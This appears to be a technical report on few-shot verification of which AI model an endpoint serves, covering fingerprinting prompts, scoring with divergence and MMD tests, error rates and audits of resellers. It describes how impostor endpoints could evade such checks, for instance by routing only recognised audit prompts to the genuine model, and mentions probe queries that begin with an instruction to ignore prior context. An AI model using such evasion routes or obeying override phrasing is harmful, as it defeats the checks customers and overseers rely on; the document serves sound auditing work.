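# Few-shot verification of an AI system's identity from enrolled reference samples

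## What the verifier is asked to confirm

Few-shot identity verification checks which AI system is running behind an interface when its outputs are the only evidence. A verifier stores a small set of outputs from a known system and later compares them with new outputs from a system that an operator claims is the same one. The logic and most of the vocabulary come from biometrics, where a new voice recording or face image must match one the person gave at registration. The procedure can verify language models, agents built on them, and image and speech generators.

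Such a check is useful to customers who buy access to language models through resellers. A customer who wants GPT-5 can buy access from OpenAI or from a third-party service with its own endpoint, the network address at which a provider serves a model under an advertised name. Either way the customer sends text and gets text back. In *Real Money, Fake Models*, Zhang, Jiang and colleagues (2026) identified 17 such unofficial services that 187 research papers had relied on, and audited three of them on eight models each. Eleven of the 24 endpoints failed a fingerprint check. Two of the services sold a "GPT-5" whose answers most resembled those of GLM-4-9B, an open model with nine billion parameters, and one of the two charged the official GPT-5 price. These two endpoints scored only 2 to 8 percentage points below the official one on a competition mathematics benchmark, so a customer judging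 by answer quality could easily have missed the difference.

Asking a model for its name does not reliably identify it. In *LLMmap*, Pasquini, Kornaropoulos and Ateniese (2024) asked a range of models and found that Microsoft's Phi-3-mini answered "GPT-4", while several models from smaller developers named OpenAI as their maker. A provider can also write any name into the system prompt, the hidden instructions that precede the user's text.

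### The four steps

A protocol by Bruckner (2026), in *One Token Is Enough*, is simple enough to follow from start to finish.

To enrol the authorised artefact, which is the exact model version or agent that the operator claims, or has permission, to run, the verifier first collects labelled outputs from a deployment it trusts, such as the developer's own service. Bruckner's prompts are ten trivial requests for a one-word answer (a random number between 1 and 100, a colour, a city, a coin flip), asked in four languages, normally thirty times each. Language models are bad at picking at random, and their biases differ. Asked in English for a number up to 100, Qwen3-Max gave 42 every time, while Claude Sonnet 5 favoured 47 and Llama 3.3 favoured 53. The reference consists of the tallies of answers for the forty combinations of request and language.

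Next the verifier sends the same prompts, or a sample of them, to the endpoint under test. The answers that come back are the probe. To score the probe, the verifier compares the two tallies for each combination with the Jensen–Shannon divergence, a measure that is 0 when two distributions are identical and 1 when they have no answer in common, and averages over the $k$ combinations used:

$$s = \frac{1}{k}\sum_{i=1}^{k} \mathrm{JSD}\left(\hat p_i^{\,\mathrm{ref}},\ \hat p_i^{\,\mathrm{probe}}\right)$$

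The last step is the decision. The verifier accepts the claim if $s$ is no larger than a threshold $\tau$, and otherwise rejects it.

Other verifiers follow the same four steps but carry them out differently, including the last. *KBF* (2026), which compares several auditing methods, uses three different acceptance rules: the claimed model's reference is the nearest of all stored references, a statistical test finds no significant difference between probe and reference, or the similarity passes a single threshold used for all models. Under all three rules, the verifier trusts that the reference is labelled correctly. If the trusted deployment was already running a different model at enrolment, every later check will confirm the wrong model.

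### What "the same system" can mean

An accepted probe supports a claim of sameness, and there are at least five such claims that an operator might be making.

The loosest claim concerns only the model family. *Token Counts Are Not Model Lineage* (2026) counts two endpoints as a match if they share a named family, even if they differ in size, version or service tier. By this definition, the claim would still be true if a customer paid for a model with 70 billion parameters and received its sibling with 8 billion.

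A stricter claim is that the system is a particular checkpoint, meaning one specific set of trained weights. This is usually what a buyer has in mind. Evidence about a model's family can conflict with evidence about its checkpoint. Bruckner found that a Llama derivative from Nvidia gave answers closer to those of Qwen models than to those of any Llama model, presumably because heavy further training had replaced the behavior it inherited from Llama.

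A provider may also serve a quantised copy of the model, with the weights rounded to fewer bits to save memory. Whether this counts as the same model depends on the contract, but a verifier may be unable to detect the difference. In *Are You Getting What You Pay For?*, Cai, Shi and colleagues (2025) found that text classifiers did no better than chance at telling quantised copies from the originals, although classifiers of this kind separate different models about 98% of the time.

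The fourth claim is about a checkpoint in a given configuration, with a certain system prompt and certain decoding settings (parameters, such as temperature, that control how a model's answers are sampled). Some verifiers ignore the configuration on purpose. Pasquini and colleagues trained theirs on answers collected under many system prompts and settings, so that it would recognise the model whatever the configuration. This is useful for identifying a model inside an unknown application, but acceptance then reveals almost nothing about the configuration. In the audit by Zhang and colleagues, Gemini-2.5-flash passed the fingerprint check at all three services, yet its accuracy on medical examination questions fell from 83.82% at the official endpoint to about 37% at each service. The auditors suspect that the services ran the genuine model with a reduced reasoning budget, but they could not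 confirm it. *Referential Security as a New Paradigm for AI Evaluations* (2026) treats configuration changes as a problem in their own right, because the configuration behind an unchanged model name can drift from week to week. Methods that pool many answers to tell models apart average out this variation.

The broadest thing a verifier can be asked to confirm is the whole agent, which is a model together with its harness. The harness is the software that builds the model's context, runs its tools and returns their results. The same model can behave differently in two harnesses, so Wang, Xie and colleagues (2026), in *Who Is Behind the Harness?*, collect separate references for each. Confirming the model inside an agent does not establish which tools the agent has or what it is allowed to do with them.

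The identity claim needs to be specified before enrolment starts, because references collected only under a model family's name cannot support a claim about a particular configuration. References can, at least in principle, support such a claim if they come from a dated model version and the system prompt and decoding settings are recorded.

### Verification, identification and open sets

Verification compares a probe with one claimed source and returns a yes or a no, while identification compares it with every enrolled source and picks the most likely one. Scagnetto (2026) gives these standard definitions in *Verification and Identification in ECG biometric on large-scale*, a study of recognising people by their heartbeat, and also distinguishes closed sets from open sets. Every probe in a closed set comes from an enrolled source, but a probe in an open set may not, so the system must be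 able to answer "none of these".

The GPT-5 case shows what goes wrong when the two distinctions are not kept clear. The fingerprint check was an identification, because it measured the distance from an endpoint's answers to each stored model and reported the nearest. GLM-4-9B was the nearest, but at distances of 20.9 and 23.5, farther than any of the eight official endpoints was from its own reference. A nine-billion-parameter model is also unlikely to score as close to GPT-5 in competition mathematics as these endpoints did. Zhang and colleagues say that a match supports an identity without proving it. The finding that these endpoints did not behave like the official GPT-5 is well supported, since a separate statistical test gave the same result. It is much less certain that GLM-4-9B was behind them, because the real source may have been a model the auditors had no reference for, or GPT-5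 in an altered configuration.

An unenrolled model can also cause a false acceptance. If the rule is to accept whenever the claimed model is the nearest match, an impostor unlike any enrolled model can still pass, because some enrolled model is always nearest and it may be the claimed one. *AdaptPrint* (2026) tests for this by removing the true model from the candidate pool, so that any name the system accepts is a false acceptance. A verifier of commercial endpoints should assume an open set, since nobody can enrol every model that a provider might substitute.

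### Error rates

A verifier can go wrong in two ways. The false accept rate is the share of impostor probes that it accepts, and the false reject rate is the share of genuine probes that it rejects. Suppose that ten probes have produced these scores, where a lower score means a closer match:

- genuine: 0.08, 0.12, 0.15, 0.24, 0.36
- impostor: 0.19, 0.31, 0.44, 0.52, 0.60

| Threshold | Genuine rejected | Impostors accepted | False reject rate | False accept rate |
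|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.17 | 2 of 5 | 0 of 5 | 40% | 0% |
| 0.27 | 1 of 5 | 1 of 5 | 20% | 20% |
| 0.40 | 0 of 5 | 2 of 5 | 0% | 40% |

Moving the threshold reduces either false acceptances or false rejections and increases the other. At a threshold of 0.27, both error rates are 20%, which is the verifier's equal error rate. This figure allows a quick comparison between verifiers, but few operators would choose to work at that threshold. Scagnetto's heartbeat system has an equal error rate of 2.53%, but it rejects 18% of genuine probes when limited to one false acceptance in ten thousand.

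Bruckner reports an equal error rate of 7.3% over 165 models. Suppose 50 of 1,000 endpoints are dishonest. With both error rates at 7.3%, the verifier would reject about 46 of the 50, but it would also reject about 69 honest endpoints, so most of its rejections would be wrong. The 7.3% figure probably understates the error in real use, because each genuine trial compared two halves of one model's answers, gathered over the same period through the same mix of providers. When Bruckner took the reference from one provider and the probe from another, the chance that a genuine probe scored closer than an impostor fell from 97% to 88%. Part of that drop may not be error, because some providers may have been serving a model other than the one they advertised, and without ground truth there is no way to tell correct rejections from mistakes.

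Audit papers often treat a flagged endpoint, rather than a confirmed identity, as the positive result. In Zhang and colleagues' work, a "false positive" is an honest endpoint that the check flags, which is a false reject in this report's terms.

### Few samples and no retraining

In speaker recognition, "few-shot" means that each speaker is enrolled with only a few utterances. In *VoxBlink2*, Lin, Cheng and colleagues (2024) enrolled each speaker with one, three or five utterances and tested the system with both enrolled and unenrolled voices. With 6,000 enrolled speakers and a threshold that accepted 1% of unenrolled voices, the system correctly named 66% of enrolled speakers after one utterance each and 87% after five. With only 60 enrolled speakers, the figures were 93% and 98%.

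What counts as one sample is less settled for AI systems. Pasquini and colleagues treat a set of eight answers as one enrolment sample. Bruckner's full reference takes 1,200 answers, which can be called few only because each is one word long and the whole set costs about 21 cents per model. The number of probe answers also matters. In Bruckner's study, the equal error rate fell from 23.3% with one combination of request and language to 10.6% with eight and 7.3% with all forty.

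The second requirement is that a new artefact can be added just by storing samples. The closed-set version of LLMmap doesn't meet this requirement, because it is a classifier whose last layer has one output for each of 42 models, and adding another model means a new layer and new training. The open-set version does meet it. It uses an encoder, a network that turns a set of answers into a vector, and keeps a database of labelled vectors. To enrol a new model, the verifier sends it the eight prompts and stores the resulting vector, without changing the encoder. Scagnetto's system works the same way. It is trained as a classifier over known patients, and Scagnetto then discards the final layer, which is of no use for new patients, and keeps the encoder.

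Leaving the encoder fixed costs some accuracy. The closed-set LLMmap named the right model 95.3% of the time. The open-set version managed 91% for models that had figured in the encoder's training and 81.2% for models that had not, which is the figure that counts for few-shot use. (All three come from picking one name out of 42, so they are not verification error rates.)

A useful test for any method in this field is therefore how much the verifier must refit to enrol one more model. Bruckner's method has no trained encoder and needs only a new reference. Open-set LLMmap needs a new vector, and closed-set LLMmap needs a new classifier. The threshold, which is easy to overlook, may also need refitting. If it is set from the pooled scores of all enrolled models, as under the third rule in *KBF*, adding a model in principle shifts it. Keeping the old threshold avoids the refit but leaves the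 error rates for the new model unmeasured.

### Three kinds of impostor

The simplest impostor is another model served unaltered under the wrong name. Bruckner's 7.3% applies only to this kind of impostor, because each impostor trial compared one model's ordinary answers with another's.

A provider can also use partial substitution, answering some requests with the claimed model and the rest with a cheaper one. If it mixes them at random, the probe contains some genuine answers, which move its score towards the reference. If it recognises the verifier's prompts and sends only those to the claimed model, every answer in the probe is genuine and no scoring method can detect the substitution, even if all other users get the cheaper model.

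The third kind is the imitator, an impostor altered so that its outputs resemble the enrolled references. Bruckner argues that imitation is self-defeating because matching a model's answers to arbitrary everyday prompts amounts to running the model, but this holds only if the prompts are arbitrary. If the verifier's kind of question is predictable, an imitator needs to match only the answers to those questions. Bruckner did not test whether the fingerprint survives rewording of the prompts.

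### Ownership claims

Ownership verification is a related problem that uses similar tools and is often also called fingerprinting. *Targeted Counterfactual Fingerprinting for Black-Box LLM Ownership Verification* (2026) describes a developer who suspects that someone else's service runs the developer's model or a derivative of it. The developer has the original weights and can use them to design the prompts, whereas the customer of an endpoint often has only text from a trusted source. The two tasks also require opposite treatment of altered copies. In their survey *Implicit Identity Technologies for LLMs*, Liu, Wang and colleagues (2026) count fine-tuning and quantisation among the ordinary changes under which an ownership signal should stay stable. A method that meets this standard will still match a quantised copy, but a customer who paid for the full-precision model may want to detect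 that substitution.

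## Choosing prompts and enrolling references

A verifier has to settle on its prompts before it collects anything, because a reference can only be compared with answers to the same or very similar prompts. Pasquini and colleagues give two conditions for a useful one. Let $M_v(q)$ be the answer of model version $v$ to prompt $q$, let $s$ be a configuration (a system prompt, decoding settings and any framework around the model), and let $d$ be a distance between answers. The verifier wants the first of these averages to be large and the second to be small:

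$$\mathbb{E}_{v,v'}\big[d(M_v(q),\,M_{v'}(q))\big] \qquad\qquad \mathbb{E}_{s,s'}\big[d(s(M_v(q)),\,s'(M_v(q)))\big]$$

Different models should answer a prompt differently, and one model should answer it in much the same way when its settings change or it is sampled again. With Bruckner's one-word requests, for example, the median Jensen–Shannon divergence was 0.075 between two halves of one model's answers to a request and 0.489 between the answers of two different models.

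A question with one correct answer usually fails the first condition. Any competent model asked for 7 × 8 will reply 56, so the distance between models is zero. Only mistakes can distinguish the models, and two models of similar ability may not make enough of them. This applies when the verifier scores only the answer. If it scores the full text, the wording can still differ. Pasquini and colleagues' selection procedure kept "Is the number 12 prime?" as one of eight prompts from a random pool of thirty.

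Prompts also need to work as a set. Pasquini and colleagues found that strings of random characters did poorly alone but could improve accuracy when combined with other prompts, because a few models or configurations respond to them unusually.

### Ordinary instructions

The least conspicuous prompts are requests that any customer might send. Pasquini and colleagues drew three sets of thirty prompts at random from Stanford Alpaca, a collection of 52,000 everyday instructions such as "Recommend a movie for me". With enough of these prompts, a classifier trained on the answers identified the right model out of 42 about 90% of the time. Three of their specially written queries were enough to reach the same accuracy.

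Ordinary prompts, such as a request for a film recommendation, require more queries, but a provider cannot easily recognize them as part of an audit. The verifier can also draw a new set at any time, although a trained classifier would then need new answers from every model and retraining.

### Queries that draw out identity

For LLMmap's standard set, Pasquini and colleagues assembled about fifty candidate queries, some handwritten and some generated by ChatGPT. They built the set greedily, adding at each step the query that most improved the classifier's accuracy, which levelled off at eight queries. Four of the final queries are about who created the model, which model it is, how large its training dataset is and when that data ends. Three more are about how to build a bomb, whether climate change is a pressing issue and whether 9/11 was real. The other is a greeting that mixes French,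 English and Spanish.

False answers can still help identify a model. Phi-3-mini incorrectly identifies itself as GPT-4, while Phi-3-medium correctly identifies itself as Phi, so their answers distinguish them. Refusals also help because models phrase them differently, and a system prompt rarely changes whether a model refuses to explain bomb-making. A system prompt can more easily change the name a model gives, so three of the eight queries begin with an instruction to ignore everything that came before. Adding this instruction to the question about the model's creator raised accuracy by 4%.

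Queries like these are easy to recognise. Pasquini and colleagues simulated an application that replaced answers mentioning a developer or containing stock refusal phrases. This cut LLMmap's accuracy by more than half, although switching to other types of query restored most of it. Further training can also change the answers. Of five derivatives of Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct, the one that moved furthest from the original was a medical model that had begun to describe itself as a product of OpenAI.

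### Training an encoder once

LLMmap's open-set encoder learns to judge whether two sets of answers come from the same model. To train it, Pasquini and colleagues sent the eight queries to each of 42 models under 75 simulated configurations, varying the system prompt, sampling settings and surrounding framework. An off-the-shelf text-embedding model turns each query and each answer into a vector. A small network with about eight million parameters then combines the eight query-answer pairs into one vector of 384 numbers.

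Contrastive learning trains the encoder on pairs of answer sets. The encoder learns to place the two sets' vectors close together if they come from the same model under different configurations, and far apart if they come from different models. This teaches it to ignore differences in configuration.

The verifier then stores one vector, called a template, for each newly enrolled model. If the trusted deployment allows different system prompts and settings, the verifier can send the queries under several of them and average the resulting vectors. To identify a probe, the verifier runs it through the same encoder and names the model whose template has the highest cosine similarity to the result, meaning the two vectors point in the most similar direction.

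Pasquini and colleagues tested the method on ten newer models that they had not used to train the encoder or choose the queries. It identified the right model 81.7% of the time. Accuracy was about the same for models from families absent from the encoder's training (82.0%) as for relatives of the training models (81.4%). However, each template in this test was an average over the whole set of training configurations, so the result does not show how well a template made from just eight answers would work.

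Two later teams got worse results when they used LLMmap to trace altered models back to their originals. In *Beyond QA Matching* (2026), LLMmap ranked the correct parent first for 5 of 22 suspect models and in the top three for 11. *Fingerprinting LLMs via Prompt Injection* (Hu, Jiang and colleagues, 2025) tested it on derivatives of Llama-3-8B, where it recognised 79% of the further-trained copies but only 33% of the quantised ones. It also attributed 56% of the quantised models from other families to Llama. This test used five templates and always took the nearest as the match, so "none of these" was not a possible result.

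### One-word answers and number sequences

Bruckner's verifier uses only text from the endpoint, but it needs some control over how the model answers. It sets the temperature to 1, turns off any reasoning before the answer, and uses a system prompt that requires a single word. The models' biases are strong enough to show up in small samples. In the median case, a model's most common answer made up 71% of its replies.

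The method covers only models that can answer without reasoning first. Bruckner excluded models that always reason before answering, because their answers come from a different process. He also excluded some flagship chat endpoints that used 40 to 60 tokens to produce one visible word, which suggested hidden reasoning. The reported error rates therefore do not cover such models.

In *One Sequence Is Enough*, Meng, Sun and colleagues (2026) get many such choices from one answer by asking for 294 integers between 1 and 355. They tested 51 models, including recent ones such as GPT-6 Astra and Claude Opus 5.5. Their classifier identified the right model half the time from the first 32 integers, 92.7% of the time from all 294, and 97.1% of the time from four complete answers. With four answers, every error was a confusion between models from the same developer. But the classifier is closed-set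 and was trained on about 70 answers per model, so enrolling another model requires retraining it. The training and test answers were also random splits of one collection, so it is unclear how well the method transfers to a different service.

Other designs ask for random sequences of two symbols, or put multiple-choice questions to agents.

### Prompts optimised on the weights

A verifier that has the authorised model's weights can calculate which prompts will be most distinctive. Hu and colleagues do this in a method called LLMPrint. They take two words from one category, such as "cat" and "dog", and start with the instruction "Randomly output a word from your vocabulary". They then search for a 20-token suffix that makes the model slightly prefer one of the two as its first word. If $z^+$ and $z^-$ are the model's raw scores for the preferred word and the other word, the search minimises

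$$-\log\sigma(z^+-z^-)\;+\;\alpha\,|z^+-z^-|\;+\;\beta\,\max\Big(0,\ \log\!\!\sum_{k\neq +,-}\! e^{z_k}-z^+\Big)$$

where $\sigma$ is the logistic function and $\alpha$ and $\beta$ set the weight of the second and third terms. The first term rewards the preference. The second keeps it small, so that an unrelated model has a good chance of leaning the other way. The third stops the rest of the vocabulary from crowding out both words, which would make the preference fragile under further training or quantisation.

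Repeating the search for each of 300 word pairs gives 300 prompts, and the model's preferences on them form the reference. To test an endpoint that returns only text, the verifier sends each prompt 100 times, notes which of the two words comes first more often, and counts how many of these preferences agree with the reference. The endpoint passes if its agreement is at least 1.64 standard deviations above the average for 13 unrelated models. If the endpoint reports token probabilities, one query per prompt is enough.

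Using only text output, LLMPrint recognised 87–96% of further-trained copies and 81–98% of quantised ones, depending on the base model, and accepted at most 1.5% of unrelated models. More sampling did not always help, as false acceptances for Llama-3-8B rose to 9.3% with 200 repetitions per prompt. Hu and colleagues attribute this rise to chance agreement.

LLMPrint is an ownership test, so a fine-tuned or quantised copy counts as a correct match. Customers of closed models cannot use it, because they do not have the weights.

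Near-ties between words can also be found without access to the model's internals. *Token-Efficient Change Detection in LLM APIs* (2026) describes B3IT, a method that samples an endpoint until it finds prompts whose two likeliest first tokens are almost tied. At low temperature, a tiny change in the model can then visibly change which token it outputs. Such prompts were easy to find on most production models. B3IT uses them to detect changes in an endpoint, so it doesn't need references from any other source.

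The table compares the main options. The results come from different tasks and cannot be used to rank them.

| Prompts | Access needed for enrolment | Answers per probe | Models tested | Result |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Everyday instructions | Text | Up to 30 | 42 | About 90% named correctly, closed set |
| LLMmap's eight queries | Text | 8 | 42 | 95.3% closed set; 81.2% for models left out of training |
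| One-word requests | Text, with reasoning off | About 120 or 600 | 165 | Equal error rate 10.6% or 7.3% |
| Integer sequence | Text | 1 | 51 | 92.7% named correctly, closed set |
| LLMPrint's optimised prompts | Weights | 30,000 | 5 base models, 696 derivatives | 81–98% of derivatives accepted; at most 1.5% of unrelated models |

### Trusting the label

If a model's weights are public, a verifier can download them and generate correctly labelled references itself. Otherwise, it has to collect the references from an endpoint it already trusts, normally the developer's own.

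An unofficial reseller cannot supply the reference samples, because they would record whatever the service happened to be running. Zhang and colleagues count a service as a "shadow API" only if, among other things, it sells access on its own credentials or credits and does not publicly document where it sends requests.

Even established providers can return different answers for the same model. Bruckner collected his answers through OpenRouter, a marketplace that passes requests to many providers, and compared 34 pairs of providers serving nominally the same model. The median distance within a pair was 0.227, compared with 0.140 for two halves of one model's answers and 0.463 for two different models. Ten pairs were further apart than the closest 5% of different-model comparisons. GPT-4 from Microsoft's Azure service and GPT-4 from OpenAI were 0.392 apart, and two deployments of Llama-3.2-3B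 were 0.716 apart. Updated weights, quantisation or caching could explain such gaps without dishonesty. A reference labelled "GPT-4" is therefore ambiguous unless it also records the provider and the date.

Comparing two supposedly trustworthy sources before enrolment would expose such a disagreement but wouldn't show which source was right. It would also miss a model whose official name conceals what it is. Bruckner found that Palmyra X5, which the company Writer markets as its own model, was as close to an open Qwen model as two samples from one model typically are to each other. He does not claim to know why. A verifier that enrolled Palmyra X5 from Writer's own service would probably accept that Qwen model as Palmyra X5.

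High accuracy does not show that the labels are correct either. Meng and colleagues took their labels from the collection records and gathered answers through several interfaces, without controlling system prompts or reasoning modes. If one source had served the wrong model throughout, the same wrong label would appear in both the training and test data, and the classifier would score well by repeating it.

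Repeating prompts at enrolment could also make a model look far more predictable than it is, because a provider that stores its replies could send back the same one each time. Bruckner checked for stored replies by looking for requests that always got the same answer unusually fast, and found no sign of them.

### When references go stale

A provider can replace a model without changing its name. *Log Probability Tracking of LLM APIs* (2025) reports hourly checks on 189 endpoints from ten providers over more than four months, using the probabilities the endpoints reported for single tokens. The checks found 37 suspected changes on 29 endpoints, about 15% of those monitored. These are statistical detections, and most remain unexplained. When the researchers asked about earlier suspected changes, the providers Lambda and Nebius AI both said they could not share details, and Nebius added that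 it makes changes regularly.

After such a change, a verifier using an old reference may reject an endpoint that is honestly serving the current model under that name. Whether this is a mistake depends on the identity claim. A customer who was promised a particular dated version would want the rejection, while one who bought "the latest version" needs a new reference. Bruckner left out endpoints that always point to the newest version, because they do not correspond to one stable checkpoint. He measured stability only over a short period, so his results do not establish how many months a reference will last.

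Collecting new references is cheap for some methods. Monthly renewal at Bruckner's 21 cents per model would cost roughly $2.50 a year. LLMmap needs eight new answers for each configuration the verifier wants to cover, while Meng and colleagues' classifier would need new training data. LLMPrint's prompts will often still work after an update that only trains the same base model further, so the verifier doesn't have to renew them but may not notice the update.

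Frequent monitoring can show when enrolled references need renewing. Tracking token probabilities costs about 14 cents per year, compared with $146 and $332 for the two alternatives in the same comparison. If an endpoint returns only text, B3IT offers similar accuracy at about a thirtieth of the cost of the next best text-only methods.

The verifier must get a replacement reference from the trusted source, because the endpoint it is checking may be serving the substitute it is meant to catch. It also needs evidence that the source changed for a legitimate reason. If the developer announces a new version, the verifier can enrol it under a new label. If the trusted source changes without explanation, the verifier must either keep a reference that may reject honest endpoints or enrol a model that nobody has identified.

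## Comparing a probe with the stored references

A language model sampled at an ordinary temperature rarely writes the same paragraph twice, so a verifier has to judge whether the new and stored answers could be samples from the same distribution, rather than look for exact matches. Tallying the answers is enough for Bruckner's one-word requests. But when answers are a sentence or longer, almost every one occurs only once, and two tallies from the same model may have no entries in common. The verifier then needs a distance between the two sets that takes into account how similar the answers are, even when none are identical.

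### Maximum mean discrepancy

Gretton, Borgwardt and colleagues (2012), in *A Kernel Two-Sample Test*, built a statistical test on such a distance, the maximum mean discrepancy (MMD). It starts from a kernel, a function $k$ that scores how similar two answers are. Let $x$ and $x'$ be two independent answers from the authorised model to some prompt, and let $y$ and $y'$ be two from the endpoint. Then

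$$\mathrm{MMD}^2=\mathbb{E}[k(x,x')]+\mathbb{E}[k(y,y')]-2\,\mathbb{E}[k(x,y)]$$

Here $\mathbb{E}[k(x,x')]$ is the average similarity between two answers from the authorised model, and $\mathbb{E}[k(y,y')]$ is the same average for the endpoint. $\mathbb{E}[k(x,y)]$ is the average similarity between an answer from the authorised model and one from the endpoint, and it is subtracted twice to balance the other two terms. If the endpoint runs the authorised model, all three averages are equal and the sum is zero. If it runs something else, answers tend to be more similar within each source than between the two, and the sum is positive.

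The name "maximum mean discrepancy" (MMD) comes from an equivalent definition. If a function gives every answer a score, the verifier can compare the two models' average scores. The MMD is the largest difference between these averages that any function in a certain class can produce, and the kernel determines the class.

Suppose the authorised model, asked to choose between two colours, answers "red" with probability 0.7 and "blue" with probability 0.3, while an impostor answers "red" with probability 0.4 and "blue" with probability 0.6. Let the kernel be 1 if two answers are the same word and 0 if they differ. Two answers from the authorised model agree with probability 0.7² + 0.3² = 0.58, two from the impostor with probability 0.52, and one from each with probability 0.46. The squared MMD is therefore 0.58 + 0.52 − 2 × 0.46 = 0.18. With this kernel, the squared MMD equals the squared distance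 between the two sets of answer frequencies, here 0.3² + 0.3². *AgentProv* (2026) shows this in a test of which tools an agent picks.

The choice of kernel matters a great deal for longer text. Exact matching can in principle detect any difference between two distributions, but it can't do so when every answer in the samples is different. A kernel that only compares whether answers are correct is too coarse to separate two equally accurate models.

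### Model Equality Testing

Gao, Liang and Guestrin (2024), in *Model Equality Testing*, looked for a kernel that works with small samples of long answers. The one they settled on counts the positions at which two answers to the same prompt have the same token:

$$k(y,y')=\sum_{i=1}^{L}\mathbf{1}\{y_i=y'_i\}$$

$L$ is the maximum length, and padding fills out shorter answers. If each word were one token, "the red car stopped" and "the blue car stopped" would score 3. Answers to different prompts score 0, so the test only compares answers to the same prompt.

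This kernel compares each position separately, so it can't distinguish a model that says "red circle" half the time and "blue square" the other half from one that says "red square" and "blue circle" equally often. Despite this limitation, Gao and colleagues found that it worked better in practice than the exact-match kernel. With 250 answers to prompts from Wikipedia, the position-counting kernel flagged copies with 4-bit weights 93% of the time, compared with 5% for the exact-match kernel.

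The verifier uses a permutation test to decide whether the distance is large enough to reject the endpoint. It pools the reference and probe answers, then repeatedly shuffles the pool, splits it into two groups of the original sizes and calculates the MMD between them. If both sets of answers came from one model, the original split is like any random split, and its MMD should be typical of the shuffled ones. The p-value is the share of shuffled splits whose MMD is at least as large as that of the original split. If 12 out of 1,000 shuffled splits have an MMD that large, the p-value is 0.012, and a verifier working at the 5% level rejects the endpoint.

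The 5% level limits only the false reject rate, provided the reference and probe answers were collected under the same conditions. The false accept rate depends on how much the impostor differs from the enrolled system and how many answers the verifier has, so a high p-value may just mean that the sample was too small.

Gao and colleagues estimated how often the test detects quantisation and watermarking, in which a provider biases the choice of words so that it can later recognise its own text. They asked models to continue 25 short Wikipedia passages in five languages, at temperature 1, and used an average of ten 50-token answers per passage. The median detection rate was 77.4%, but rates varied a lot between models. The test detected copies with 8-bit weights every time for the two Llama models with 70 billion parameters, but only 8% of the time for Llama-3.1 8B.

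This still beats Cai and colleagues' text classifiers, which did no better than chance. The test also detected further training more than half the time after a single pass over 1,000 training examples, even when those examples were code and the test prompts were Wikipedia passages.

Replacing the whole model was easier to detect. Gao and colleagues compared 13 models character by character, which weakens the test but allows for different tokenisers. They detected every substitution between model families in all trials, but detection rates within the Llama family ranged from 53% to 100%. A cheaper model from the same family is therefore harder to detect than a model from another developer, and it is also a natural choice for a provider that wants to save money unnoticed.

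The test needs only text from both sides. A verifier that can run its own copy of the model has other options. For example, *DiFR* (2025) describes a rank test, which checks how highly the local copy ranks the endpoint's tokens by probability.

### The 2024 survey of endpoints

In July and August 2024, Gao and colleagues applied the test to 31 endpoints from nine providers serving four Llama models. Since Meta had published the weights, they could generate the references themselves. They allowed for two legitimate versions, at 32-bit and 16-bit precision, and flagged an endpoint only if its answers differed significantly from both. They also repeated each test on ten samples and required a rejection in at least half of the repeats.

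Eleven endpoints failed. Amazon Bedrock and Perplexity failed on all four models, Groq on two and Fireworks on one. The endpoints from Azure, Deepinfra, Replicate, Together and Anyscale all passed. The paper discloses that Liang is a co-founder of Together AI. Each audit on one set of prompts cost less than a dollar.

A failure shows that the endpoint's output differed from that of Meta's weights as Gao and colleagues ran them, but not why. The estimated distance between Perplexity's Llama-3 8B and the original was about the same as that between the original and GPT-3.5 Turbo. Perplexity's version also gave less varied answers than the reference and solved none of the problems in a coding benchmark where the original solved 17%. A lower temperature could explain the reduced variation but would not obviously explain the drop in coding. Small differences in prompt format can matter too. Llama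 3.1's default format inserts the current date, and Gao and colleagues noticed from token counts that the providers were not using that format. If they had kept the default for their references, they might have flagged honest endpoints.

A pass is weaker evidence than it may seem. Gao and colleagues ran the same procedure on copies they had altered themselves, and it flagged them at these rates:

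| Alteration | Llama-3 8B | Llama-3.1 8B | Llama-3 70B | Llama-3.1 70B |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 4-bit weights | 100% | 100% | 100% | 100% |
| 8-bit weights | 0% | 12% | 100% | 92% |
| Watermark | 12% | 45% | 50% | 6% |

An endpoint that passed was probably not serving 4-bit weights, but for the two smaller models, an endpoint serving 8-bit weights would nearly always have passed. Together, which had disclosed that it used quantisation, passed on all four models.

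The results are more than two years old, so they aren't evidence of what these providers serve today. The rates in the table will stay relevant for longer, because they show that a test can be reliable for one alteration and nearly useless for another on the same model.

### DistDNA

Model Equality Testing assumes that the verifier can collect its references under the same decoding settings as the probe. When Gao and colleagues sampled one set of samples at temperature 0.5 or 1.5 instead of 1, the test rejected the genuine model in 97–100% of trials. This sensitivity is useful if the operator has promised a particular temperature, but it is a problem if the verifier only wants to know which model is running, since a provider may override the requested settings without saying so.

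Hu, Yu and colleagues (2026), in *DISTDNA*, designed a method for this second case. (They are not the team behind LLMPrint.) DistDNA uses 20 open-ended instructions and collects four answers to each, 80 in all. An off-the-shelf text encoder converts each answer into a vector $z$ of 768 numbers, scaled to length 1, so that answers with similar meanings lie close together. The kernel compares two vectors:

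$$k(z,w)=\exp\left(-\frac{\lVert z-w\rVert^2}{2\sigma^2}\right)$$

The similarity equals 1 when two vectors are identical and falls towards 0 as the distance between them grows. The constant $\sigma^2$ determines how quickly it falls. Hu and colleagues fix $\sigma^2$ in advance at the median squared distance between answers to a separate set of 20 prompts.

DistDNA then calculates the squared MMD for each prompt separately and averages the 20 results. Pooling the answers would mean comparing an answer about cooking with an answer about history, and the much larger differences between topics would obscure the differences between models.

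To allow for unknown settings, the verifier enrols each checkpoint eight times. Each of the eight references has its own randomly chosen temperature and top-p, a setting that restricts sampling to the likeliest tokens whose probabilities add up to $p$. Both values lie between 0.7 and 1. This makes 640 stored answers per checkpoint. DistDNA measures the distance from the probe to every reference and names the checkpoint that owns the nearest one:

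$$\hat m=\arg\min_{m}\ \min_{r\in\mathcal{R}_m}\ \hat d^{\,2}(\text{probe},r)$$

where $\mathcal{R}_m$ is the set of references for checkpoint $m$. Enrolling another checkpoint just means storing eight more references. Hu and colleagues also tried a trained alternative, a support vector machine that learns boundaries between the checkpoints from the same references.

### How often DistDNA finds the right checkpoint

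The main test used 115 checkpoint entries, mostly small open models. They included 17 versions of Pythia, an open research model, in two sizes. Versions of the same size differed only in the random seed used for training, which made this part of the test demanding. Hu and colleagues probed every checkpoint at 36 combinations of temperature and top-p, each ranging from 0.1 to 1.0, so many probes used settings well outside the enrolled range.

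DistDNA identified the right checkpoint 81.29% of the time by nearest reference and 89.93% with the trained classifier, compared with 0.87% for guessing. LLM-DNA, the strongest earlier method in the comparison, scored 73.66% and 84.20% respectively. The 10.36% improvement in the paper's abstract is relative; the gap by nearest reference is 7.63 percentage points. Pasquini and colleagues' LLMmap reached 63.55% by nearest reference with the same number of answers.

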